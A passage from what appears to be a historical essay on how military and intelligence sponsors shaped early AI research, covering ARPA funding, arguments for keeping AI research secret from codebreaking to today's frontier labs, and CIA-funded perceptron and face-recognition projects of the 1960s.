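Another defence of the field rests on the military share of federal research and development money in the 1950s, which Haigh puts at about 80%. If the armed forces were paying for most research, we can learn little about AI from the fact that they paid for it too. The Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. During the 1950s IBM earned more from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air defence network, than from its standard computers. Its first commercial model was informally known as the "Defense Calculator", and almost all the buyers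 were government agencies and defence contractors. AI received small sums compared with projects like these. Haigh is inclined to see AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the military money to their own obsessions.

The 80% figure covers research and development, which includes building weapons, so it does not show the share for university science. A shared patron could also have influenced all of computing, and comparing AI with neighbouring fields would not reveal that influence. Haigh's point is strongest against the claim that military funding explains AI's particular choices. For example, the Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, which manipulated symbols by rules, and the Navy paid for the perceptron, which learned from examples. The fact that the money was military therefore cannot explain why most of the field's leaders came to prefer symbolic methods,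 though the choices of particular sponsors might.

### What the funding produced

The National Research Council's 1999 assessment is the most favourable of the serious ones. It credits DARPA with creating a scientific discipline, with at least three major academic centres and many people with doctorates who took AI to other universities and into companies. It calls the returns on public investment "clearly enormous", but says the benefits are difficult to measure.

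Some of those benefits were by-products. Early AI programs had to work with logical formulas and plans, which existing programming languages handled badly, so McCarthy developed LISP. LISP needed automatic memory management, and the way it did this influenced later languages, including Java. DENDRAL led to MYCIN, a program that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and then to a commercial market for "expert systems", which apply rules taken from human specialists. Many of these systems proved brittle, and companies that had invested heavily in them were often disappointed.

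The same history suggests that without ARPA's money, AI in the 1960s would probably have been a much smaller field, and not necessarily a purer one. IBM had been one of AI's earliest supporters, but around 1960 an internal report there argued strongly against broad support for the subject. The National Science Foundation was also doing little for computing research. This is not proof, since another patron might have appeared.

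The council may be a little too enthusiastic. Its historians interviewed leaders of AI research centres, who had done well out of the system. They also left out the military value of the work, although that was the reason for the spending. A list of successes also doesn't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s many Americans worried that the armed forces had too much power over university science. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress tried to reduce that power by passing a measure named after Senator Mike Mansfield. It allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if the work had "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions or operations. As a result, someone now had to explain the military use of any research the Pentagon continued to fund.

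How much this changed AI is disputed. In the National Research Council's account, some military support for basic research fell quickly, and ARPA's managers had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness. Yet funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie did not "even diminish much". Demand for interim reports and tangible results grew, partly because Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, had made AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which drew more scrutiny.

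Other pressures followed within a few years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical report on AI for Britain's research council, and the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's programme. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and into work with a defined mission. According to Haigh, the law that restricted ARPA also dates from 1973, not 1969. Because so many causes came so close together, nobody can attribute the change to the amendment alone.

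Haigh also doubts that the field as a whole suffered. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, and found 1,241 in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society itself grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. He suggests that any slowdown hurt most at the famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The membership figures are good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence about freedom, because they don't show what people worked on or what they had to promise in order to do it.

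The 1980s show that funding and freedom can move in opposite directions. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years, with a showpiece for each service: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60% of the money was for industry. The National Research Council's figures for federal AI spending, in millions of dollars, cover the programme's early years:

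| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied research | 56 | 151 |
| All federal agencies, basic and applied | 105.6 | 274 |

Federal funding for basic research was higher in 1988 than in 1984, so researchers who wanted to work on the theory of intelligence had more money to apply for. But most of the growth was in applied work. The council warns that the budget labels "basic" and "applied" are somewhat arbitrary.

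### Which researchers had control?

Only a few researchers had this control. ARPA's system suited the people it had chosen. Others had no competition to enter and no referee's report to answer, and computers were so expensive that it was hard to work without ARPA's money. Licklider left ARPA, returned to MIT and ran Project MAC, which ARPA funded, and later went back to direct the ARPA office. Haigh concedes that this might seem "a little too cozy by modern standards".

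The effects were still visible in 1977, when McCarthy, Minsky, Simon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of them gave six of the nine invited papers at the main international AI conference, which had nearly 1,000 registrants. They may well have deserved the invitations, but researchers in a field this concentrated can neglect a good idea even if nobody decides to suppress it.

Speech recognition is the best test of this view, because a rival to the main approach succeeded. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, Roberts began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand continuous speech, at a cost of $3 million a year. Most of the groups gave their programs rules of English and information about what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, used only statistics. Their hidden Markov models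 treated speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states and calculated which words had most probably produced the sounds. Their system soon began to outperform its competitors, and in 1982 they founded a company that grew out of this work.

Defenders of ARPA can fairly point out that the Bakers flourished at Carnegie Mellon, one of its centres. But the Bakers had to move there from Rockefeller University, which lacked the speech experts and computing power they needed to pursue their idea. Their methods also owed much to engineers and statisticians outside AI. The National Research Council admired the results of concentrated funding, but it concluded that nobody could have predicted which approach would win, and that funders should therefore support competing ones, including those outside the mainstream. This criticism applies beyond the military, because a civilian agency that relied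 on a few trusted laboratories would run the same risk.

The other weakness of ARPA's arrangement was that researchers' freedom depended on the goodwill of officials. By the end of the speech programme, Carnegie's HARPY system had come closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the outset, some managers considered the programme a failure, and DARPA did not fund the planned second phase. The Stanford Research Institute had a similar experience with Shakey, a mobile robot that required basic work on planning and vision. Some of that work has lasted, but DARPA's expectations changed and it moved its money elsewhere, which hurt the institute because it had committed itself heavily to robotics. DARPA changed its approach again after 2001.

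McCarthy and Newell chose their own research problems in 1965, and none of this shows that the freedom of early AI researchers was an illusion, as Forman thought the physicists' freedom was. But McCarthy and Newell could not ensure that their successors would have the same freedom.

### Evidence that would count against it

Several kinds of evidence would count against the claim that researchers led and sponsors followed. ARPA's files from before 1969 might show that officials turned down strong proposals for having no military use, or hinted at what a laboratory should drop. Civilian-funded groups of similar ability, perhaps in other countries, might have worked on markedly different problems. Lines of work that researchers called their own might also have stopped whenever a sponsor left.

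The strongest evidence against this view would be that open research had taken its questions from secret research. Physics offers a possible example. According to Physics Today, Benjamin Wilson argued in a 2015 article that the prospect of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise in the early 1960s to nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter. The founders of the field moved smoothly between secret work for government contractors, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, and open work at elite universities. Someone who read only their published papers could take them for academics following their curiosity. To find out whether anything similar happened in AI, historians would have to compare what its leading researchers published with what they did as consultants with security clearances.

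## The view that some AI research should be secret

People who defend secrecy in research rarely deny that science does better in the open, but they argue that some results are more useful to an opponent than to anyone at home, and that publishing makes them available to both. Codebreakers made this argument before anyone applied it to AI, and they wrote one of the frankest versions for their own staff.

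### The NSA's lectures

In July 1981 the NSA issued *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a volume of lectures for newcomers to the part of the agency that protects American communications. The volume was classified Secret, so Boak had no need to persuade outsiders. He recalled that the agency had a near-monopoly on American cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970. Then companies began to sell code equipment, and academics began to publish on the subject.

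Boak thought academic work could do harm in two ways. The more likely was that the governments the NSA was listening to would learn how to improve their own codes if first-class American mathematicians studied codebreaking and published what they found. He thought it less likely that academics would publish a technique that endangered an American code. The agency therefore mainly feared losing intelligence, and research that made everyone's codes stronger could count as a loss, even though a bank would have welcomed it.

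Boak valued secrecy mostly for the delay it caused opponents, which implies that a secret can be worth keeping even if it is certain to come out. To attack a code, an opponent needs to know how the machine works, how many machines there will be, who will use them, and where and when. It needs these facts to position its listening equipment and assign its analysts, and this preparation may take years. Boak supposed that a code system introduced with complete surprise might stay safe for some years even with a fatal flaw, though he admitted that the NSA had never managed such a surprise.

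He also admitted that his colleagues were "quite capable of asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists". For example, they had insisted on secret patents for trivial devices. He accepted that there were clever people outside the NSA, and that their ideas might make up for what publication gave away. The agency had little power over academics in any case. The government paid for most of the serious unclassified work on codes, but the officials who awarded the grants came largely from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. Boak advised the agency to protect the "core secrets" and talk to its critics about the rest.

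### Inman's argument

Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA who was then deputy director of the CIA, argued for keeping some research secret in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 7 January 1982. Corson quotes the speech in *What Price Security*, and a trade magazine printed Inman's argument a month later.

In *Classifying Science*, Inman (1982) wrote that the detailed reasons for protecting information are usually "even more sensitive than the basic technical information itself". He was answering critics who said that the government had not made its case in public and so should not restrain publication. For example, if a mathematician finds a weakness in a type of code that a foreign government relies on, an official who asks the mathematician not to publish cannot give the reason openly without warning that government.

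Boak's lectures include an example about the Data Encryption Standard, a code for unclassified data that the government had published in 1977. Cynics asked whether the NSA was breaking it, and Boak said no. Asked whether the NSA could break it, he replied, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A "no" would put an upper limit on the agency's codebreaking power and a "yes" a lower limit, and either would help other governments judge how safe their own codes were.

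The argument is logically sound, but outsiders can't tell whether an official is right or exaggerating, since either would decline to explain. Inman conceded that intelligence agencies had made mistakes. He looked to Congress as a safeguard, since it could examine claims of secrecy in private. He proposed that peer review consider possible harm to the nation before research began and again before publication, with quick appeals and compensation for restrictions. His examples of sensitive fields extended beyond codes to computer hardware and software, lasers, manufacturing methods and crop forecasts.

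William Carey, the association's executive officer, replied in the same magazine that officials would search proposals for keywords and restrict whatever they found. He accepted some secrecy. US law treats basic research related to nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, and Carey thought this had served the country reasonably well, although other countries still learned to build the bomb. He said that if cryptology needed the same treatment, officials should argue for it before Congress. But he rejected broad restrictions on science in general. He preferred "security by achievement", staying ahead by doing better research, to "security by concealment".

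In February 1982, the computer scientist Peter Denning pointed out in *Letter to Admiral B. R. Inman from Peter J. Denning* that many defence agencies paid for public research because they thought open results had the best chance of becoming useful products. That September, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, introducing *Scientific Communication and National Security*, also credited openness with adding to American military strength.

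### From codes to AI models

The modern argument for secrecy starts from the risk of theft. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, which a thief can copy as a file. The methods used to train the model can also be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, explains that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To use the method, though, the thief needs chips, data and engineers.

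Methods are harder to guard, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable are very short. An overheard phone call could reveal the basic idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways a method might leak, many of which don't involve hacking.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for state-level secrecy in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he described AI companies' security as little better than an ordinary start-up's. He cited the indictment of a Google employee accused of taking AI files by pasting source code into a notes program, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading them. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, discusses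 a large model whose weights leaked from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Aschenbrenner expected that secrets kept from China could become worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, whereas American export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese companies' computing costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year from better methods alone. Aschenbrenner used nearly the same rate. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four, and only if the rival makes no progress of its own. Aschenbrenner expected further gains on top of the trend, but his estimate still depends on rivals being slow to find the same improvements.

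China's DeepSeek complicates his argument for secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to show how good methods can make up for scarce hardware, since its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. But at least part of that success came from DeepSeek's own innovations, which American secrecy could not have prevented.

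Another argument for secrecy is that some findings help attackers more than defenders. Techniques for improving a model after its main training often cost little, so a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download. If the improved model made it easier to build a weapon, publishing the technique would help people who could never have trained a model themselves. This is a good reason to withhold particular findings, but a weaker one to withhold general improvements, which also help doctors and people who defend computer networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question of whether to spread such improvements "highly contested" and take no position on which methods should be secret.

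Aschenbrenner's last argument concerns safety. If the United States led by one or two years, he wrote, its developers could spend some of that time making sure that a very powerful system was under control, perhaps by delaying for six months. With a lead of one or two months, they would not have time to do this. He also argued that companies would not protect the lead on their own, because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown to improve security falls behind its competitors, while the country bears much of the harm from theft.

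To resist a determined foreign state, he wanted data centres cut off from the internet and researchers working in the secure rooms used for classified material, with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that protection at this level might need government help. They also expect it to restrict daily work more than guarding weights would, because it has to cover people and conversations. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that protecting even the weights from foreign states requires unprecedented security.

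### Proposals for a national project

In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The AI companies would probably work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than become state property. He called his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also argued that no other arrangement was sane.

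One reason he gave was that he did not want the head of a company to control what might be the most powerful weapon in existence. He trusted the courts, laws and constitutional checks that had restrained American governments for centuries. But several of those checks depend on people outside the government knowing what it is doing, and his project would have been secret.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its key recommendations. Under the proposal in the USCC's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), Congress would fund long contracts with AI and cloud companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a rating that put them ahead of other orders. The recommendation does not mention secrecy, although the original Manhattan Project was famous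 for it. According to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commission was still pressing for the programme the following February.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how a president might do this under existing law. The Defense Production Act lets the government control the supply of essential materials and services, and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government took up the computing power needed to train the most advanced models, it might in effect stop anyone else from training them, without formally nationalising a company.

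*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points to electricity, steel, explosives and the internet. Armed forces depend on all of them, but governments have mostly been customers, and often not the largest. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's essay series against events up to May 2026 and found that many of its technical forecasts were holding up but most of its political programme was not. The AI companies had not merged, the government had not used the Defense Production Act for an AI Manhattan Project, and export controls had loosened. Some of the dates Aschenbrenner gave had not yet arrived.

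### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. With difficulty, Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Germany mismeasured graphite's neutron absorption and concluded that it was too high for this use. The Germans had no published figure to check his against, and in Aschenbrenner's account they turned to heavy water and never recovered.

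If this account is right, secrecy helped the Americans by leaving a German mistake uncorrected. But secrecy can also leave a side's own mistakes uncorrected, because a cleared group has fewer people to find them. Boak's lectures offer a mild example. He doubted public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, because he thought the keys would be long and an impostor could easily deceive users. He allowed that it might be useful for sending ordinary keys among small groups. Sending keys did become one of its main uses, but for nearly everyone who uses the web. Many people who worked in the open also underestimated the idea, so secrecy may not have caused his error, but nobody outside the agency could read his objections and answer them.

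According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued more broadly in 1989 that secrecy does more harm than good in a long technological rivalry, so open societies will end up with better technology and better security. Carey had made a similar comparison with Soviet science. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the Soviet Union differed from the United States in many ways besides secrecy.

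Strict security also slows the people who work on defence. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, AI researchers could have to wait for approval before running experiments, face limits on the data they can take out, and have less access to the newest models, on which they would most want to test safety measures. Volkov and colleagues suggest a compromise in which outside auditors examine models in secure reading rooms. This would include some critics, but only those the company or government admits.

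Rivals may also find the same result themselves, as academics did with public-key cryptography after British codebreakers discovered it in secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the time until this happens as part of a method's "shelf life", which may be weeks or years. Boak's argument allows for this, since he valued delay. But a secret that lasts three months seldom justifies years of background checks and closed laboratories, and nobody can know in advance how long a secret will last.

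### Openness about what?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes kinds of openness that much of this dispute treats as one. He asks how each kind would affect two problems: whether people can make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and whether those who control it will use it for the common good.

| What developers are open about | In favour | Against | Bostrom's judgement |
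|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Benefits spread sooner, and one group is less likely to monopolise them | The race becomes closer, so the leader cannot pause | Less costly now than when advanced AI is near |
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can help and can correct wishful thinking | Details may reveal other secrets | Good, if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up | Mixed |
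| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust and cooperate | Little | Generally welcome |

His case against open science and code applies whichever country is ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. If a finished system needs six more months of work to make it safe, a developer with a long lead can do that work, but one with twenty close rivals probably cannot, because at least one of them is likely to go ahead without it. Secrecy preserves the option to pause, though a developer may instead use its lead to go faster.

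Bostrom, however, favors openness for safety research. Developers regularly see what their system can do, because it either performs a task or fails. They get much less evidence about whether it is safe, so optimism is more likely to mislead them and outside critics are more useful. A government that classified an entire AI project to keep out spies would also shut out these critics.

Bostrom thought a project might publish at first and close later, because early discoveries will probably have spread by the time they matter most. Its early openness would therefore not guarantee that it would share the benefits. When he wrote, leading companies published much of their work, but by 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, they had stopped publishing their advances.

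### Company secrets and state secrets

Those companies closed their research without any classification order. In 1982, Inman had answered his critics by arguing that academics accepted limits on publication from corporate sponsors, so they could hardly object in principle when the government asked for the same. His point about consistency has some merit, but a professor who signs a company's contract has agreed to its terms and can look for another sponsor, while Inman's proposal also covered scientists who had taken no government money.

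The law also treats corporate and state secrecy differently. A company can dismiss or sue an employee who reveals a trade secret, but it cannot stop an independent discoverer from publishing the same idea. A state can imprison people for disclosing classified information, and Aschenbrenner counted that threat among the government's advantages. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that state secrecy conflicts with citizens' right to know what their government does, which they need to take part in governing. A company owes the public less explanation, although that becomes harder to accept if its product is as dangerous as its executives say.

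The arguments about theft apply to both, because a stolen file is equally useful whoever owned it. So do the objections about uncorrected mistakes, slower defenders and rediscovery. For example, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking sensitive information.

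The national security argument is harder to apply to companies. A company that withholds a method may be protecting the country, its profits or both, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. The secrecy may also protect very little. Aschenbrenner joked that American companies' security was so poor that they shared their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. If he was right, the companies' secrecy was depriving the field of open criticism without keeping much from China, the rival it was supposed to stop.

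## Did secret sponsors choose the problems? Perceptrons, face recognition and machine translation

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA paid for research on three problems that now belong to AI: finding objects in aerial photographs, recognising faces and translating Russian. In each case researchers had already started on the problem, or on something close to it, before the agency became involved. If secret money had distorted the field in the way that Forman thought military money distorted physics, we would expect the agency to have proposed the problems first. It had more influence over which version of each problem researchers worked on.

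### How the perceptron learned

The Mark I Perceptron, which the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo built with Navy money, took in images through 400 light sensors arranged in a 20-by-20 grid. Each sensor was either on or off, depending on how much light reached it. Wires ran from the sensors, in a partly random pattern, to a layer of "association units". Each unit added up the signals it received and fired if the sum was large enough. The machine then multiplied each firing unit's output by an adjustable weight, added the results, and gave one of two answers depending on whether the total was positive or negative.

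Training changed only the weights. A worked example on paper from June 1962, which the CIA kept with its report on the machine, shows how this worked for a tiny perceptron with ten association units. It had to tell the letters P and E apart, with a positive total meaning P and a negative total meaning E. All ten weights started at zero, and a fixed 10 was added to every total.

The first P gave a total of 10, which was correct. The first E also gave 10, which was wrong. The trainer corrected an error by moving the total about as far onto the correct side of zero as it had been on the wrong side, so this total had to fall by 20. Three association units had fired for that E, so the trainer lowered each of their weights by about 7. The new total was 10 − 21 = −11, which was correct. A correction for one letter could spoil the answer for another, so the trainer had to go through the letters several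 times. By the end, the totals for four Ps in different positions ran from 1 to 6, and those for four Es from −3 to −1.

The weights only recorded which sensors a shape tended to cover. A tank in another corner of the picture, or pointing another way, covered different sensors, so the earlier training might not help. Engineers could either train the machine on the tank in every position and at every angle, or shift, turn and resize each image to a standard form before the perceptron received it. They called the second method "prenormalization", and the CIA would devote much of its effort to it.

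### Spy photographs, before the spies

Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, said in a 1960 reply that he wanted to understand human learning and the behaviour of networks (reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron*, a 2025 book of poems and documents about him). His colleague Albert Murray explained in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* that the Mark I was the simplest machine that might behave like some part of a brain's visual system. The laboratory had not designed it for photo interpretation or any other job.

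The Navy nevertheless paid the laboratory to find out whether it could help with aerial photographs. Murray presented the results at a conference in Washington in March 1961 and published them in a technical journal that September. The Mark I registered only 400 points and no shades of grey, so a real photograph came out as a jumble of black spots. For the realistic tests, the laboratory therefore traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and projected the silhouettes onto the sensors.

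| What the machine had to find | What it had to ignore | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 59% |
| An X-shaped cross, one look | Other shapes and patterns | 12 of 12 | 27% |
| An X-shaped cross, four looks | Other shapes and patterns | 6 of 6 | 3% |
| A ship on a cluttered background | The background alone | 20 of 24 | 12% |
| An aircraft inside a protective wall | The aircraft alone, the wall alone, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 | 6% |

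In the first test, the machine mistook every E and every O for an X. It did better when it combined the answers from four readings, with the image in a slightly different place each time. These were small tests on easy images. The ship, for example, could appear anywhere on the grid but always pointed the same way.

Murray thought a worthwhile machine might search large amounts of mostly uninteresting film for a single kind of object. He described much the same task in print two years before John Cain, the head of research and development at the CIA's photo-interpretation centre, whom O'Connor credits with defining this use. Cain's 1963 account described the centre's needs more precisely. The laboratory's first report on the subject dates from November 1960, only a month after Lundahl requested image-recognition equipment, so the Navy project was probably under way before he wrote.

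### The CIA takes an interest

By March 1963 the Navy was running out of money for the work. Lundahl wrote a note to Cain asking, "Is this device (Perceptron) something we want to support?" On 19 March, Cain's staff attended an unclassified briefing on the perceptron with people from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Three days later they went to another unclassified briefing, on a rival machine called Conflex I.

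Conflex I, short for "conditioned reflex computer", was a compact relative of the perceptron that its makers had begun in late 1960 under an Air Force contract. In an impressive demonstration, it learned to identify pictures of people. Cain's staff thought that small, energetic groups like this one might produce the first practical device. They found the Cornell work, whose Navy funding would end in June, "deliberate, comprehensive and slow". But they told Lundahl in April that the centre should definitely support it, because the rest of the field used it as a reference point.

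The Cornell laboratory reported in December 1962 that a perceptron-type system had correctly classified 444 of 450 objects in an experiment, including two Soviet airliners, an American fighter, ships, tanks and buildings. It also correctly rejected 262 of 270 other shapes. But these were synthetic silhouettes, already separated from their surroundings. In a real photograph, a system must first find where the object begins and ends, and shadows, overlapping shapes and vague outlines make this hard.

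The laboratory had a conventional computer do this before the perceptron did anything. The program compared each point in the photograph with a square frame of points around it. It counted the point as part of an object if its brightness differed from the frame's average by at least twice the standard deviation and by at least one step on a 16-step scale. Small frames broke buildings into pieces and large ones ran them together, so the program needed frames of several sizes. It then isolated each object, centred it, turned it upright and adjusted its size. This left recognition, the task that had made the perceptron famous, as the last and easiest step.

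### What the photo-interpreters needed

The National Photographic Interpretation Center said in June 1963 that it wanted all this because trained people still had to look through huge amounts of film that showed nothing important or repeated what they had already seen. It said better viewing equipment would no longer help much. O'Connor traces the complaint about repetition to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American aircraft flew 168 low-level missions over known sites in less than 25 days. The centre's first goal was a machine that could scan film quickly and pick out the photographs likely to have intelligence value. The machine was one item in a long programme that also included light tables, measuring instruments and film dryers, and involved about 35 companies.

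The work soon focused mainly on the perceptron's sensitivity to position. The CIA's *Research and Development Project Approval Request for an Automatic Target Recognition Study* (1965) says there was little hope of a successful device until somebody solved this problem. By then the centre was paying a company to build a scanner that would standardise images before passing them to Conflex I. The company was testing it on pictures of American tanks at different angles, partly hidden or in shadow. The centre expected that an operational system might follow in about two years if a further study went well.

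In the security entries on that request, the line marked "AA", which probably stands for "agency association", is Confidential, while the lines for what appear to be the title and the work are unclassified. If these readings are right, the CIA was hiding its interest in the research but leaving the research itself open.

The CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes a more troubled project. Conflex I's disc memory failed, so the researchers simulated the machine on two small computers, which could compare only two classes of object at a time. Partway through, the sponsor told them to stop defining operational goals and designing a prototype, and to concentrate on testing. They showed that their scanner gave similar error rates when an object moved or turned, but they did not have enough pictures. They wanted several hundred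 examples of each of several hundred kinds of target. The Army and Air Force supplied some pictures, mostly of civilian subjects.

The centre had a great deal of satellite film, which it could hardly have sent to an unclassified project. The researchers did not blame secrecy for their shortage, but it may well have hampered them more here than anywhere else, because it kept the best available training data from the people trying to build a machine that learned from examples.

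### Did the CIA drop the perceptron?

In January 1966 the centre drew up a larger contract, the CIA's *Automatic Target Recognition Program* (1966). The centre had received fifteen proposals and planned a five-year programme with a nine-month first phase. This time the work itself was classified Secret. The centre wanted to automate six tasks, including throwing out empty film, finding changes at known sites and counting similar objects. It judged every existing system too slow, too low in resolution, too error-prone and unable to cope with the variety of real images.

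O'Connor says that this contract ended perceptron research at the centre. This is a reasonable inference, but the form never mentions the perceptron. It lists four promising systems. One came from the Air Force's research centre at Rome, New York, where Cain had noted in 1963 that the work on automatic target recognition derived from the perceptron. Another, Minos II, was a trainable machine that the Stanford Research Institute had built for the Army. So the centre seems to have given up on Cornell's machine but not on machines that learned. It was also trying methods that needed no learning. The CIA's *Contract Inspection Report for Automatic Image Recognition by Coherent Optical Techniques* (1965) records tests of an optical system on shadows and changes of perspective.

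In November 1969, nine years after Lundahl's first request, the centre was still planning for automatic target recognition, according to the CIA's *Imagery Interpretation Instruments & Techniques* (1969). Its next prototype, due in September 1970, would only sort film by cloud cover, using an optical method. Machines to find man-made objects would come later, and machines to identify and count military equipment were not expected until 1975 or 1976.

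O'Connor's explanation of the centre's interest starts with overworked interpreters and too much film. *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (Irwin, 2024) starts instead with James Gibson, a psychologist who studied perception for the military in the Second World War and later became Rosenblatt's mentor. In Irwin's reading, a "target" is something an institution has marked as hostile in advance, so that recognising it can lead automatically to action. The CIA used this idea in its perceptron tests and in its training of human interpreters. Gaps in photographic coverage made American officials afraid of weapons they could not see, and encouraged them to be ready to act first.

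The surviving paperwork mostly supports O'Connor, since it is overwhelmingly about workload, and the centre's first aim was to get rid of film with nothing on it. The 1966 form gives Irwin a little support, because it includes a prediction that interpreters will have less time to extract some kinds of information. Murray even added a footnote saying that he did not mean "target" as a military term, although his test images included a ship and a sheltered aircraft. A backlog of film doesn't explain, however, why everyone assumed that the machine's job was to match images against a list of things already known to matter. Irwin offers an explanation for that assumption, which is compatible with O'Connor's account. But documents about overtime are not enough to support her larger claim that the wish to act faster produced automatic target recognition.

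The CIA's need best explains the direction of its perceptron work, but other sponsors shared that need. The 1965 request lists similar projects at the Air Force, the Navy and two Army organisations, so much the same research would probably have gone ahead without the CIA. Secrecy had more effect on what people later knew about the work than on what research was done. Murray's experiments were in print by 1961, but O'Connor says nobody published an account of the CIA's evaluation until he did in 2022.

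### Bledsoe's faces

The mathematician Woody Bledsoe worked on nuclear weapons at Sandia before he helped to set up Panoramic Research, a small company in California. In 1959 he and Iben Browning published a method for recognising printed characters by computer. It used a grid of 150 photocells, grouped at random into 75 pairs, and recorded which combinations of light and dark each letter produced. Recognising faces was a natural next step after his years of work on letters.

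Shaun Raviv's *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* (2020), a Wired article that draws on Bledsoe's papers, suggests that the face recognition project was at least partly Bledsoe's idea. In January 1963 he proposed studying whether a simple face recognition machine was feasible, starting with ten faces and hoping to go on to thousands. The King-Hurley Research Group agreed within about a month. According to e-flux's *Society of the Psyop, Part 2*, King-Hurley was a CIA front, which the agency used to contract Bledsoe that year to build a system for identifying people from photographs. This makes the project sound like the agency's idea, and somebody may have told Bledsoe beforehand what would get funded. But the proposal was his, and it built on his published work.

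Bledsoe first planned to adapt the letter-recognition method to faces, but this ran into the same problem as the perceptron. Two photographs of one person with the head turned differently can have less in common, point by point, than photographs of two different people. Bledsoe avoided this by having a human operator mark the pupils, the corners of the eyes, the hairline and other features on each photograph with an electronic tablet. An operator could process about 40 photographs an hour. The computer then calculated 20 distances from these points, such as the width of the mouth and the gap between the pupils.

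The program then had to work out how far the head was turned or tilted and correct the distances to what they would have been from the front. This required the head's three-dimensional shape, so Bledsoe used a standard head based on measurements of seven real ones. Finally, the program compared the corrected distances with those for every face on file and returned the closest matches. A result was good if this list was short and included the right person.

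Bledsoe left for the University of Texas in 1966, and the work continued at the Stanford Research Institute, where Peter Hart was his main collaborator. Raviv describes a 1967 test that used two photographs each of 400 white men. On a set of 100 faces, the fastest human took six hours to match the pairs, and the computer took about three minutes. People did better with turned heads and bad photographs, while the computer did much better with ageing. The times favour the computer because they leave out the human labour of marking the features, which would take five hours for 200 photographs at 40 an hour.

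Little of this appeared in print. Bledsoe described the method in technical reports for Panoramic between 1964 and 1966. Three of his colleagues later explained in a memorial essay, *Woody Bledsoe: His Life and Legacy* (1996), that an unnamed intelligence agency had paid for the work and allowed little publicity. Raviv reports that King-Hurley was later identified in court cases as a shell company that had also bought aircraft for the CIA.

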